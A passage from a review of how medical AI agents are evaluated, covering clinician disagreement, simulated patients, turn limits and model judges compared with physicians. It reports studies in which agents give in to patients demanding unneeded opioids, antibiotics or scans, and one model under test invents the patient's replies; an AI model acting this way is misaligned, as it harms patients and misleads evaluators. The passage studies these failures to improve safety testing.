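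The physicians disagreed no more on cases where medicine has no clear answer than on others. Missing information, however, more than doubled the odds of disagreement. If a transcript omits how severe the woman's pain is, one doctor may assume it is mild and another that it is not. Researchers can reduce this disagreement by writing fuller cases, but probably not by much, because missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained. The paper concludes that better rubrics alone will not raise the upper limit on agreement.

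### What averaging can and cannot repair

Given this evidence, a sceptic could fairly argue against using clinicians as the standard. If two clinicians can disagree on whether an answer is acceptable in up to two fifths of comparisons, an agent's result depends partly on who rates it, and another panel might have failed it. A model judge that matches the first panel might not match the second, and there would be no obvious reason to prefer either panel. This is a serious problem for the 22 studies with one or two raters.

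The usual reply is that a panel's average can be stable even when its members are not. If raters' errors are independent, some will be too generous and others too harsh, and the errors will partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If r is the correlation between two individual raters' scores, the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k raters is:

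panel correlation = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4, which is poor, two panels of three would correlate with each other at 0.67, two panels of five at 0.77 and two panels of ten at 0.87. So a panel of five can be a decent standard even though no single member would be.

Averaging over cases also helps, and whether a study needs more cases or more raters depends on its purpose. For comparing two agents overall, rating many conversations once each is usually better than rating a few conversations many times, provided several raters share the work. But to find out whether a judge catches the dangerous conversations, researchers need the right label for each conversation, which takes several raters per conversation.

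The two versions of the AMIE study fit this pattern. The preprint had 149 cases, each rated by one specialist, and AMIE did better than the doctors on 28 of 32 criteria. The *Nature* version added ten cases and had three specialists rate each case, and AMIE did better on 30 of 32. The overall result hardly changed, but in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology, the preprint found AMIE at least as accurate as the doctors and the *Nature* version did not. None of the ten new cases were in that group, so the change in raters is the most likely explanation. The group had only 15 cases, so a single specialist's opinion can change the result.

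Averaging does not remove errors that all the raters share. If every specialist gives half a point too much for a long, well-organised reply, the average will be half a point too high, however many specialists there are. In the AMIE study, such a bias would have favoured AMIE, which wrote much more than the doctors. Raters can also share habits of practice. All the clinicians who tested OMNI had trained in Australia, and Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that regional norms may have influenced the ratings.

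The clinicians rated the AI's answers to the Reddit questions alongside replies from Reddit users whom the forum had tagged as physicians. Agreement between individual raters was modest, but the pooled ratings clearly separated the two groups, with the physicians' replies doing worse on nine of the ten qualities. Some of that gap could come from a shared taste for long answers, since people answering strangers on a forum for free tend to be brief. But the raters did not always favor length, and they complained 35 times about irrelevant or wordy content. A bigger panel of similar clinicians would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it was bias. Researchers could test for bias by cutting the answers to the same length or recruiting raters who trained elsewhere.

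## How a multi-agent simulated consultation is built and scored

In a multi-agent simulated consultation, language models play every role in an exercise similar to an OSCE station. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses four models, and later systems have similar designs. The medical dialogue agent under test plays the doctor and starts with little more than the reason for the visit. A second model plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. A third holds the examination and test results and returns them on request. The fourth, the moderator, has the correct diagnosis and checks the agent's answer against it.

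### Turning a written case into a patient

The cases usually come from exam questions, published case reports or hospital records. For AgentClinic, GPT-4 put each case into a structured file, which people then checked.

Many exam questions don't describe a patient to simulate. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) therefore uses a model to filter out questions about definitions, disease mechanisms or images that the text does not describe. More than 90% of the questions in two collections modelled on the US licensing exam passed the filter, but only 10–15% of those in three broader collections did. From each remaining case, AutoMedic gives the agent the patient's age and sex, the simulated patient the complaint and history, and a "clinical staff" model any test results.

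A profile for the woman with chest pain might look like this:

| Fact | Who holds it | When the agent learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, aged 52 | Agent | At the start |
| Chest pain since yesterday | Patient | In her first message |
| Pain is behind the breastbone | Patient | If it asks where the pain is |
| Pain is worse on swallowing | Patient | If it asks what makes it worse |
| No breathlessness or sweating | Patient | If it asks about either |
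| Pain does not spread | Patient | If it asks about the arm or jaw |
| Started doxycycline five days ago | Patient | If it asks about new medicines |
| Takes the capsule in bed with a sip of water | Patient | If it asks how she takes it |
| Father died of a heart attack at about her age | Patient | If it asks about family or worries |
| Normal heart tracing | Test-results model | If it requests one |
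| Gullet irritated by doxycycline | Moderator | Never |

Errors can enter a simulated consultation before the dialogue begins. Exam questions often leave out parts of the history, and AutoMedic fills these gaps with plausible details that are not supposed to change the answer. If it made this woman a heavy smoker, a cautious agent would have more reason to suspect her heart, but the answer key would still give a problem with her gullet. AutoMedic never invents test results, because deciding which tests to order is often the point of the question. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a simulated psychiatric patient, recommends keeping invented details distinguishable from those in the source.

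Hospital records have a different problem, which is that whoever wrote the discharge summary already knew the diagnosis and may have picked out the details that fit it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured the effect of this hindsight using 1,053 emergency admissions. Four fairly small models, choosing among 50 groups of diagnoses, were right 25.4% of the time from information available on arrival, 39.7% from a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not close the gap, because words like "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) are still clues to the answer.

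Some of the extra detail may be what any doctor would have learned by talking to the patient, so hindsight may explain only part of these gaps. Six agents that could order tests also did better with the benchmark summaries, by 7.2 percentage points on average, but their ranking barely changed. Hindsight is therefore a bigger problem for estimating how often an agent would be right in a clinic than for choosing between agents.

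The agent may also have seen the case and its answer during training. Schmidgall and colleagues think turning a question into a conversation reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. An agent that recognised the woman's case from her first message could ask about doxycycline from memory. New cases, such as those clinicians wrote for KlinikeBench, avoid the problem until a later model trains on them.

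### Deciding what the patient gives away

The simulated patient has to withhold most of its information until the agent asks for it. The strictest way to ensure this is to stop the patient from improvising. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the patient opens with basic details and the main complaint. When the agent asks a proper question, the patient model returns the matching entry in the record word for word, or a fixed reply if the record has no such entry. This prevents inventions, but the answers don't sound like a real patient's. The fixed reply is also the same whether the patient doesn't have a symptom or nobody recorded it.

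*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) gives the simulated patient more freedom. The patient can be terse, long-winded or convinced of its own diagnosis, but it may answer only the question asked and state only facts from the case.

In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) limit which facts the simulated patient can reveal after each question. They break each case into the smallest statements that make sense alone, so "a painful, recurrent rash" becomes three facts: there is a rash, it hurts and it keeps coming back. A model then selects up to three facts relevant to the question, and the patient answers from those. When the researchers added this limit to a simple simulated patient, the share of facts that GPT-4o-mini collected fell from 51% to 44%, but its diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

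Even with such rules, a simulated patient may be too cooperative, and *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that this can inflate an agent's scores. The patient may also leak the diagnosis. Most designers guard against this by not telling the patient model the diagnosis, and direct leaks seem rare. For *ClinDEF* (2025), five clinicians reviewed 200 simulated cases and found that in 99.0% of them neither the patient nor the examiner model had disclosed the diagnosis prematurely. The clinicians were looking for direct disclosure, but a patient can also reveal the diagnosis without naming it, for example by saying "it feels as if my capsule got stuck."

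Invented symptoms are more common. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) found them in 24.2% of an unchecked patient model's responses. Having a model check each response reduced this to 17.8%, and giving the checker medical vocabulary entries matched to the patient's record reduced it to 6.7%. A fabricated symptom can lead a good agent to pursue the wrong disease, which lowers the agent's score even though the patient model caused the error.

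In *DischargeBench*, a supervising model reads every message from the patient model before the agent sees it. If a message contains a serious failure, the supervisor discards it and makes the patient model try again, up to twice. The supervisor never blocks the agent, because the test is meant to reveal the agent's mistakes.

For AgentClinic, three clinicians rated 20 complete dialogues from 1 to 10. Their average realism scores were 6.7 for the patient, 6.2 for the doctor and 6.3 for the test results, and the doctor averaged 5.8 for empathy. They complained that the simulated patients were wordy and repeated the doctor's question back. The raters' initials match those of three of the paper's authors, so this was probably not an independent review, and 20 dialogues can reveal only common faults. Testing whether simulated patients behave like real ones requires comparing them directly with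 people.

### Supplying test results

AgentClinic's test-results model sometimes returned only part of a blood count. AutoMedic's model reports only results recorded in the case and otherwise replies that the result is unavailable. This prevents it from inventing results, but an agent that orders a sensible test gets no result if the original doctors never ordered it.

The alternative is to have a model make up a result that fits the case. Zhu and colleagues found that laboratory results made up by models that had only been given instructions were much less informative than real ones. They kept 16–32% of the diagnostic signal by one measure and 43–62% by another, while results from a model trained on hospital records kept over 70% by both. The instructed models were open ones of moderate size, and the strongest current models may produce more informative results. In the same study, telling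 the model the diagnosis made its results at most 1.4 points more revealing, although designers have worried that this would give the diagnosis away.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and managing prescriptions. An agent that uses a tool correctly can still put a patient in danger, for example by booking the woman with chest pain an appointment for next week. The researchers often saw agents make this kind of mistake, carrying out a routine request without first asking about symptoms.

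### Running the conversation and stopping it

A turn is usually one message from the agent and one reply, either from the patient or from the model that holds the test results. In AgentClinic, the agent has 20 turns before it must give a diagnosis, and each test it orders uses one turn. AutoMedic also sets a limit of 20 turns, but the agent can finish sooner.

The turn limit can change the score as much as the choice of model does. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of AgentClinic's exam cases correctly with 20 turns, but 38% with 15 and 25% with 10, partly because it sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. With 30 turns, accuracy fell to 43%, possibly because the longer transcript was harder for the model to use. Results from tests with different turn limits are therefore not comparable, even if the cases are the same.

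Suppose the agent begins by asking the woman where the pain is and what makes it worse. She says it is behind her breastbone and sharper when she swallows. The agent asks about breathlessness, sweating and pain in the arm or jaw, and she has none of these. It then asks only about regular medicines, so she does not mention her short course of doxycycline. The agent requests a heart tracing, which is normal, and concludes that her gullet is irritated, probably by acid reflux.

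### Scoring the outcome and the conversation

| Item | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis is correct | Moderator | Yes |
| Facts elicited | Model judge | 5 of 8 |
| Asked about new medicines | Model judge | No |
| Said when to call an ambulance | Model judge | No |
| Empathy | Simulated patient | 4 out of 5 |
| Turns used | Automatic count | 4 of 20 |

The first line is debatable. AgentClinic's moderator can answer only yes or no when asked whether two diagnoses are the same disease. Here both diagnoses involve an irritated esophagus, but the causes differ, and a woman who treats herself for acid reflux will keep swallowing the capsules. Another moderator might well have said no. Schmidgall and colleagues did not test how much their results depend on the moderator's model or instructions. Mansouri and colleagues reduce this dependence by translating both diagnoses into standard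 disease codes and using a model only for borderline cases.

AutoMedic scores the outcome by comparing two attempts at the same case. In one, the model reads the full exam question. In the other, it interviews the patient and staff, then sees the question and answer options without the case description. All the models that Oh and colleagues tested did worse in conversation. Harvard Medical School reported the same pattern for four models in CRAFT-MD, an earlier test of this kind.

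The two models with especially large drops not only questioned patients poorly but also had trouble following the rules of the simulation. One ended conversations too early, and the other made up the patient's replies instead of waiting for them. Different instructions could fix these faults, but they probably wouldn't fix a habit of not asking about medicines.

Oh and colleagues combine the two attempts into one accuracy score:

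accuracy score = conversation accuracy × (conversation accuracy / full-case accuracy)

A model that gets 80% of full cases right and 60% in conversation scores 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, while one that gets 60% right in both settings scores 0.60. Patients would get the right answer equally often from either, so the formula penalises the first model for doing better on full cases. The formula is useful for finding models whose accuracy drops sharply in conversation, but a clinic choosing an agent should look at conversation accuracy itself.

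The efficiency score has a similar drawback. For each correct case, it is one divided by the average number of words the agent uses per turn. This discourages agents from asking a dozen questions at once, but it also penalizes them for explaining when to call an ambulance.

Schmidgall and colleagues found only a weak relationship between exam scores and performance in conversation, while Oh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75. Oh and colleagues' figure apparently pools results from six question sets, some much harder than others. If the harder sets are hard both as exams and as conversations, that alone will produce a correlation, even if exam scores are little help in choosing between models on any one set.

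### Counting what the agent found out

Like Ravenda and colleagues, Gong and colleagues separated questioning from diagnosis. They let each agent ask questions for up to ten rounds, then had GPT-5 make a diagnosis from every transcript. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when given only the main complaint and in 85.2% when given the full profile. With transcripts from GPT-4o, the best questioner, it was right in 69.2%, a little under two thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher.

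They also measured coverage, the share of a case's facts that came out in the conversation. The highest was 38.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4. Complete coverage was often impossible, because cases from the licensing exam contained 36 facts on average, and ten rounds with at most three facts each can yield only 30. Coverage also counts every fact equally, although for the woman with chest pain, the doxycycline matters more than several other facts together. GPT-5-Chat uncovered only 30.2% of the facts, but its transcripts led to slightly more correct diagnoses than Claude's.

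Two details of the set-up make the coverage score less strict than it looks. The judge receives the patient's answers but not the agent's questions, so an agent gets credit for facts that a talkative patient volunteered. KlinikeBench counts only topics the agent raised, which is a better test of history-taking. The agents also saw the possible diagnoses while asking questions. An agent that knows the answer is one of four diseases can ask whatever distinguishes them, but a doctor seeing a new patient has no such list. AutoMedic avoids this by withholding the options until the conversation ends.

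### When one model plays several parts

In AutoMedic, GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the patient and the clinical staff, rated the agents' empathy from the patient's point of view, and was one of the agents under test. Claude Sonnet 4 got the highest empathy ratings, but as with Hx2Dx, a ranking cannot rule out favouritism. Nagda and colleagues describe how Google's developers used Gemini 3 Flash as both patient and rater when comparing versions of their video agent. If the patient model phrases something oddly, a rater from the same family may not detect it, and developers may tune the agent to suit one model's tendencies.

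There is little evidence on the size of the problem. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 52% of AgentClinic's cases when GPT-4 also played the patient and 48% when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either patient, although the GPT-4 patient gave more detailed answers. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that models do better when the same model plays the patient, but with 215 cases, differences this small could be due to chance.

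Using different model families for different roles reduces a bias only if the roles that produce it are separated. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, a test of simulated therapy sessions, Gemini scored conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini played both therapist and patient. This removes the risk that the judge favours its own writing, but not the risk that therapist and patient understand each other unusually well because they share a model. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each agent with several patient models, which would show whether its score depends on one of them.

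### What simulation offers that people cannot

Simulation allows some experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people. If it were only a less expensive substitute for an OSCE, these sources of error would make it hard to justify.

Every agent can be tested on the same simulated patients. Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios, so no model could score higher by getting easier cases. Patient actors would have needed 4,000 hours to hold the resulting 12,000 conversations at 20 minutes each, the limit in the AMIE text study. The conversations still differ, because the patient's replies depend on what the agent asks and vary somewhat from run to run.

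Large samples matter most when failures are rare. The strongest models in that study failed on safety in only 1–3% of cases, for example by not giving crisis contacts in an emergency. In 1,200 conversations that is 12 to 36 failures, enough to look for a pattern. At the same rate, a study with 100 patients, the size of AMIE's clinic trial, would yield about one to three.

Simulation also allows agents to be tested on emergencies, such as a suicidal patient or a heart attack, without putting anyone at risk. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an agent that was trained on simulated patients and then tested with psychiatrists acting as patients, to avoid exposing real patients to an unproven system. Independent raters scored the trained agent above the original model in 46 of 60 pairs of consultations, so its training in simulation carried over at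 least to conversations with people acting as patients.

Finally, researchers can change one trait and keep the rest of the simulated patient the same. Mansouri and colleagues can adjust six traits, including memory, health literacy and emotional state, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding one difficulty reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. With two at once, the seven models they tested lost 15 to 25 points, and the smaller models lost the most. An actor could play the same patient as calm and then as panicking, but would struggle to keep everything else constant over 300 cases. Everything else is not perfectly constant in the simulation either, because some of the difficult patients deliberately withhold facts, such as how much they drink. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from missing information rather than from the way the patient talks.

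## Conversations on which model judges and clinicians agree

Simulation can produce far more transcripts than clinicians have time to read, so its value depends partly on whether a model can score them. For some questions, there is good evidence that model judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other.

### Whether the agent gave in to the patient

Some of the closest agreement comes from *SycoEval-EM*, which tests whether agents in emergency care give patients treatment they don't need. A simulated patient asks for opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a migraine, and keeps asking for ten exchanges whatever the agent replies. The agent's instructions include the guideline against the request. Of the 19 models tested in 75 conversations each, two never gave in and one gave in every time.

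A jury of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) labelled each conversation by majority vote. The agent could have given in, refused properly, refused badly (for example, dismissively) or avoided the issue. Two physicians at Stanford independently labelled 95 of the 1,425 conversations. The study had no funding, and its authors declared no competing interests. In numbers of conversations, the labels came out like this:

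| Label | Physician A | Physician B | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Refused properly | 47 | 42 | 53 |
| Refused badly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoided the issue | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The jury's kappa on whether the agent gave in was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936. Each kappa corresponds to two or three disagreements in 95 conversations. The agents gave in almost half the time, so neither label was rare enough to distort the kappas.

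The last row is less reassuring. The physicians thought the agent had avoided the issue in 5% and 11% of the conversations, but the jury never did, so its recall for evasive agents was zero. An agent avoids the issue if it gives a generic reply or no clear guidance, which could leave someone in pain with neither a prescription nor a plan. The jury counted 6 to 11 more proper refusals than the physicians did, about as many as the conversations the physicians called avoidance, so it probably classified most of the evasions as proper refusals.

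The voting rule is partly responsible. Gemini labelled 7.4% of the conversations as avoidance, a rate between the two physicians' figures, but the other two models never used the label, so it never won a majority. Majority voting filters out one judge's mistakes along with any correct verdict that only one judge reaches. Sending a conversation to a clinician whenever any judge reports avoidance would have kept these cases.

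Gemini also played the patient, which might have biased its verdicts. When the researchers repeated the vote on all 1,425 conversations without Gemini, 99.4% of the classifications stayed the same.

Giving in is unusually easy to recognise because the patient repeats one request, and by the end the agent has either agreed to it or not. Every request was also already inappropriate under the guidelines, so neither the jury nor the physicians had to work out what good care would be.

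### How a chatbot responds to suicide risk

Rating a chatbot's response to someone who may be suicidal takes more interpretation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with clinicians on this task in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, as part of validating VERA-MH, an automated safety test run by Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care.

The researchers simulated 90 conversations in which language models played ten different users and talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, trained on the rubric together. Three of them then rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. The rubric covers whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. On each of these five items, the clinicians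 could rate the chatbot as following best practice, falling short without much risk to the user, or having "high potential for harm". They could also mark the item as irrelevant to the conversation. Four models then judged the same conversations with the same instructions.

The paper reports Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 between each judge and the clinicians' majority rating. Comparing the judges with a majority slightly inflates their agreement. But when the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha for the whole group was 0.76, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would have.

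The judges still missed some of the most serious faults. Of the 450 majority ratings (five for each conversation), 106 were "high potential for harm", and each judge caught between 82 and 90 of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but the lowest recall (77%), while GPT-5.2 had the highest recall (85%) and an alpha of 0.78. The gap of eight ratings could be due to chance, but a clinic that wanted a safety filter would have no reason here to prefer the judge with the highest alpha.

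The most common serious fault was failing to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. Clinicians reported it in 53% of their ratings on that part of the rubric, and GPT-4o in 50%. A reader can check for such a question by looking through the transcript. GPT-4o and the clinicians differed much more on whether a chatbot had diagnosed the user, which GPT-4o reported in 1% of its ratings and clinicians in 10%. Perhaps it is harder to distinguish "this sounds like depression" from a diagnosis.

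Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.92 for GPT-4o's own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is biased towards its own replies, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations. In practice sessions, they had agreed less about chatbots that wrote longer, broader replies. These differences are uncertain because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but they are a reason to repeat the comparison when a clinic changes its agent.

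There are two reasons to expect lower agreement elsewhere. All the clinicians came from the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and shared rules on managing risk may have made them more alike. The researchers also checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters feedback. Clinicians who learned the rubric without this help might agree less with each other and with the judge.

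### Answers to real surgical patients

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* is useful because its questions came from real patients. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic collected 1,285 questions that 112 patients had asked an AI assistant before or after surgery, along with its answers. Two physicians rated each answer independently and settled disagreements by discussion, sometimes with a third physician. They first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, which included wound care but not insurance, and then whether the assistant had responded correctly.

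The judge followed the same two steps. It also had the approved patient information the assistant could draw on, so it could often compare two texts instead of relying on its own medical knowledge. The researchers refined its instructions on 132 questions physicians had invented, then left them unchanged for the real questions. Tuning the judge on the same answers used to test it would have made it look better than it is.

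Besides the 93.1% agreement and kappa of 0.852, the study reports that the judge flagged 322 of the 357 answers physicians considered incorrect, a recall of 90%. The judge also flagged 50 answers that the physicians had accepted. A physician who read only the flagged answers would have read 372 instead of 1,285 and missed 35 of the incorrect ones.

Half of the 50 false alarms were answers that the judge marked as incomplete or not specific enough. In another ten, the assistant told the patient to contact emergency services without addressing their concern. A physician might reasonably have agreed with the judge on some of these.

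The judge and the assistant were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge could have accepted mistakes it would have made itself. Any such mistakes that the physicians noticed are among the 35 the judge missed, so the problem can't have been large here. The figures don't include mistakes that both the judge and the physicians missed.

The overall recall of 90% covers very different kinds of errors. An answer counted as incorrect if it gave dangerous advice or if the assistant could not find the information. A judge should spot the second kind easily, so recall for dangerous advice could be lower than 90%.

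The flags would also be less useful if errors were rarer. In this study, 28% of the answers were incorrect and 87% of the judge's flags were right. If an improved assistant got only 2% of its answers wrong, and the judge kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would catch 18 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers but also flag about 53 correct answers. Three quarters of its flags would then be wrong. The flags might still be useful, since a clinician would read about 71 answers instead of 1,000.

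### HealthBench and the check of its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, in May 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, the physicians who wrote its criteria came from 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply, so HealthBench tests a single reply in context rather than a whole consultation.

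The criteria are specific to each case, and each carries points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and minus 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain how the score follows from these decisions:

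case score = points for criteria met / highest possible number of positive points

The criteria for the woman with chest pain might include these:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about medicines started recently | +7 | Yes |
| Says when to call an ambulance | +9 | No |
| Explains the next step clearly | +4 | Yes |
| Tells her that her heart is fine | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 7 + 4 − 8 = 3 of 20 possible points, or 15%. Physicians have already done the hardest part by deciding what a good reply must contain and how much each element matters. The grader only has to identify these elements, even if the wording differs.

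OpenAI compared the grader with physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a label combines how often physicians agree with the grader when it uses that label and how many of the physicians' uses of the label it reproduces. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses macro-F1, explains that the average gives both labels equal weight, so it is less affected than raw agreement when one label is much more common.

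Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University repeated the check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. Macro-F1 was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 between the physicians themselves, which matches OpenAI's finding that the grader agrees with physicians more closely than they agree with each other. Hisada and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller check of 52 cases, where their graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The two checks suggest that the grader is roughly as good as another physician, but not reliably better.

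A macro-F1 of 0.707 is a lower standard than it sounds. If both raters marked half the criteria "met" and half "not met", it would mean that they agreed on about 71% of the criteria, with a kappa of only about 0.41. The kappas in SycoEval-EM were more than twice as high. Raters can interpret the same written criterion differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a passing mention of chest pain counts as a warning.

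An agent's total score averages thousands of these decisions, so it can be more reliable than any one of them, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If the grader tends to accept vague warnings, every agent that gives vague warnings will score too high. The physicians' grades are available to other researchers, who can check individual qualities for such patterns, as a later study did for completeness.

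A grader can also apply a criterion correctly but reach the wrong verdict because the criterion does not suit the patient's country. Hisada and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Ubie, had physicians adapt 79 of the cases to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and insurance rules. They graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The models ranked similarly, but 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader graded again. Hisada and colleagues also warn that grading by fixed criteria can miss errors that nobody anticipated. An agent that told the woman to take her doxycycline lying down would lose points only if a physician had written a criterion about it.

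### What the pooled figures can support

The scoping review by Li and colleagues, from May 2026, gives a wider view. It covers 134 healthcare studies that used model judges and summarises how closely the judges matched human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40–0.94 |

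These favorable figures come from at most 35 of the 134 studies, because at least one study supplied both a kappa and a correlation. Each row of the table also uses a different set of studies, so the small gap between median agreement and median kappa does not mean that correcting for chance makes little difference. In one study that reported both, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

Selective reporting may have raised the medians. Researchers usually check a judge because they want to use it for something else, such as comparing agents. If agreement is poor, they can rewrite the instructions, try another model or drop the judge, and readers may see only the version that worked. Researchers can also test several judges and feature the best one, or choose the more favorable of two measures. Chen and colleagues' judge matched at least one expert far more often than it matched the majority,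 so the choice between those figures could have changed the review's summary of agreement rates. The medians also exclude judges that were never compared with people, and there is no particular reason to think that those judges were as good.

The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Some researchers may leave out agreement figures for lack of space, or because they report accuracy instead. A fairer estimate would need studies in which researchers choose the judge, the measure and the sample of conversations before seeing any results, then publish whatever they find.

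The medians also combine very different tasks. The highest kappa, 0.88, was for judging the quality of medical images, and the highest agreement was for scoring multiple-choice questions. Both results provide little evidence about whether a model judge can rate a consultation. Results for tasks closer to conversation vary widely. GPT-4's correlation with experts was 0.92 for history-taking scored like an OSCE, while GPT-4o's was 0.48 for the safety of counselling replies.

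### Narrow questions and visible behaviour

The model judges that agreed with clinicians were given narrow questions, such as whether the agent agreed to the scan, asked about suicidal thoughts or gave an answer that matched the approved leaflet. People had written down in advance what would count, and the evidence was in the transcript. Genovese and colleagues found the same pattern in their review, where judges did best when researchers broke a long text into separate claims or gave the judge clear cues to look for.

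The relationship between a counsellor and a client is much less visible to raters. For *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), three trained experts rated 79 text-based sessions between human counsellors and their clients. They answered 12 questions on a five-point scale about agreement on goals, agreement on how to reach them, and the emotional bond. One question was whether the client and counsellor liked each other.

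The best of four models, GPT-4, had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts, and 0.47 on the emotional bond. A correlation of 0.50 means the model's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores. Another model, GLM-4, was consistent, giving almost identical ratings when it read the same session three times, but its best average correlation with the experts was only 0.47.

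Some of the gap between this result and the successes has other causes. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may do better, although in the VERA-MH study GPT-5.2 agreed with clinicians no more closely than GPT-4o did. The 79 sessions involved only four counsellors and eight clients, and the experts' average scores on each part of the scale were all between 3.5 and 4. If most sessions are about equally good, even a capable judge will struggle to rank them correctly. The experts also did not agree perfectly with one another, particularly on the bond.

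Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because the judge and the conversations stay the same while the question changes. In SycoEval-EM, the jury's kappas with the two physicians were 0.957 and 0.936 on whether the agent gave in, but 0.874 and 0.771 on whether it refused properly. The second question requires an opinion about the agent's explanation and the alternatives it offered. The physicians also agreed slightly less with each other on this question, with a kappa of 0.895, but the jury's agreement with them fell further.

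In the counselling study, GPT-4 agreed more with the experts when it had precise scoring criteria, but agreement was still far from complete. Without guidelines, its average correlation with the experts was 0.39. General guidelines, which only told GPT-4 to judge how much evidence there was for each statement, made almost no difference. Guidelines that described the behaviour required for each score raised the correlation to 0.50, whether or not GPT-4 was also told to cite evidence from the session.

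A clinic can sometimes replace a vague question with one about visible behaviour. For example, instead of asking whether the agent eased the fear of a woman with chest pain, it could ask whether the agent responded when she mentioned her father's death. A model judge would probably agree with clinicians on the answer. But both would have to mark the criterion as met even if the agent responded with a stock phrase that left her as frightened as before.

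## Criteria on which model judges and clinicians disagree

A clinic also needs to know whether an answer left out something important, included too much, or suited local conditions. Model judges have agreed with clinicians much less on these criteria, which can't be reduced to one visible act.

### Answers for Rwandan health workers

Williams and colleagues compared model judges and clinicians on eleven criteria. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions as if they were asking for help with a patient. Each of 524 questions had six answers, five from language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and one from a Rwandan clinician. Six general practitioners from a district hospital worked in two groups of three. In each group, two scored the answers and the third led the discussion of any large differences between their scores. They used five-point scales for criteria such as agreement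 with medical consensus, irrelevant content, missing information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias.

Five model judges received the same rubric, four examples of clinicians' scores and an instruction not to reward length. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

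| Rater | Equivalent criteria, out of 11 | Overall level | Odds ratio for longer answers | Odds ratio for its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 | No answers from its family |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 | 1.66 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 | 1.05 |
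| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 | 2.65 |

(The paper's discussion credits GPT-5 with one criterion instead of two.)

Combining the judges into juries helped only a little. A plain average of the five judges was equivalent to the clinicians on one criterion, fewer than Claude alone. The best jury, which gave most of the weight to Claude and Gemini, was equivalent on five. The researchers chose its weights to match the clinicians' scores as closely as possible and then tested it against those same scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

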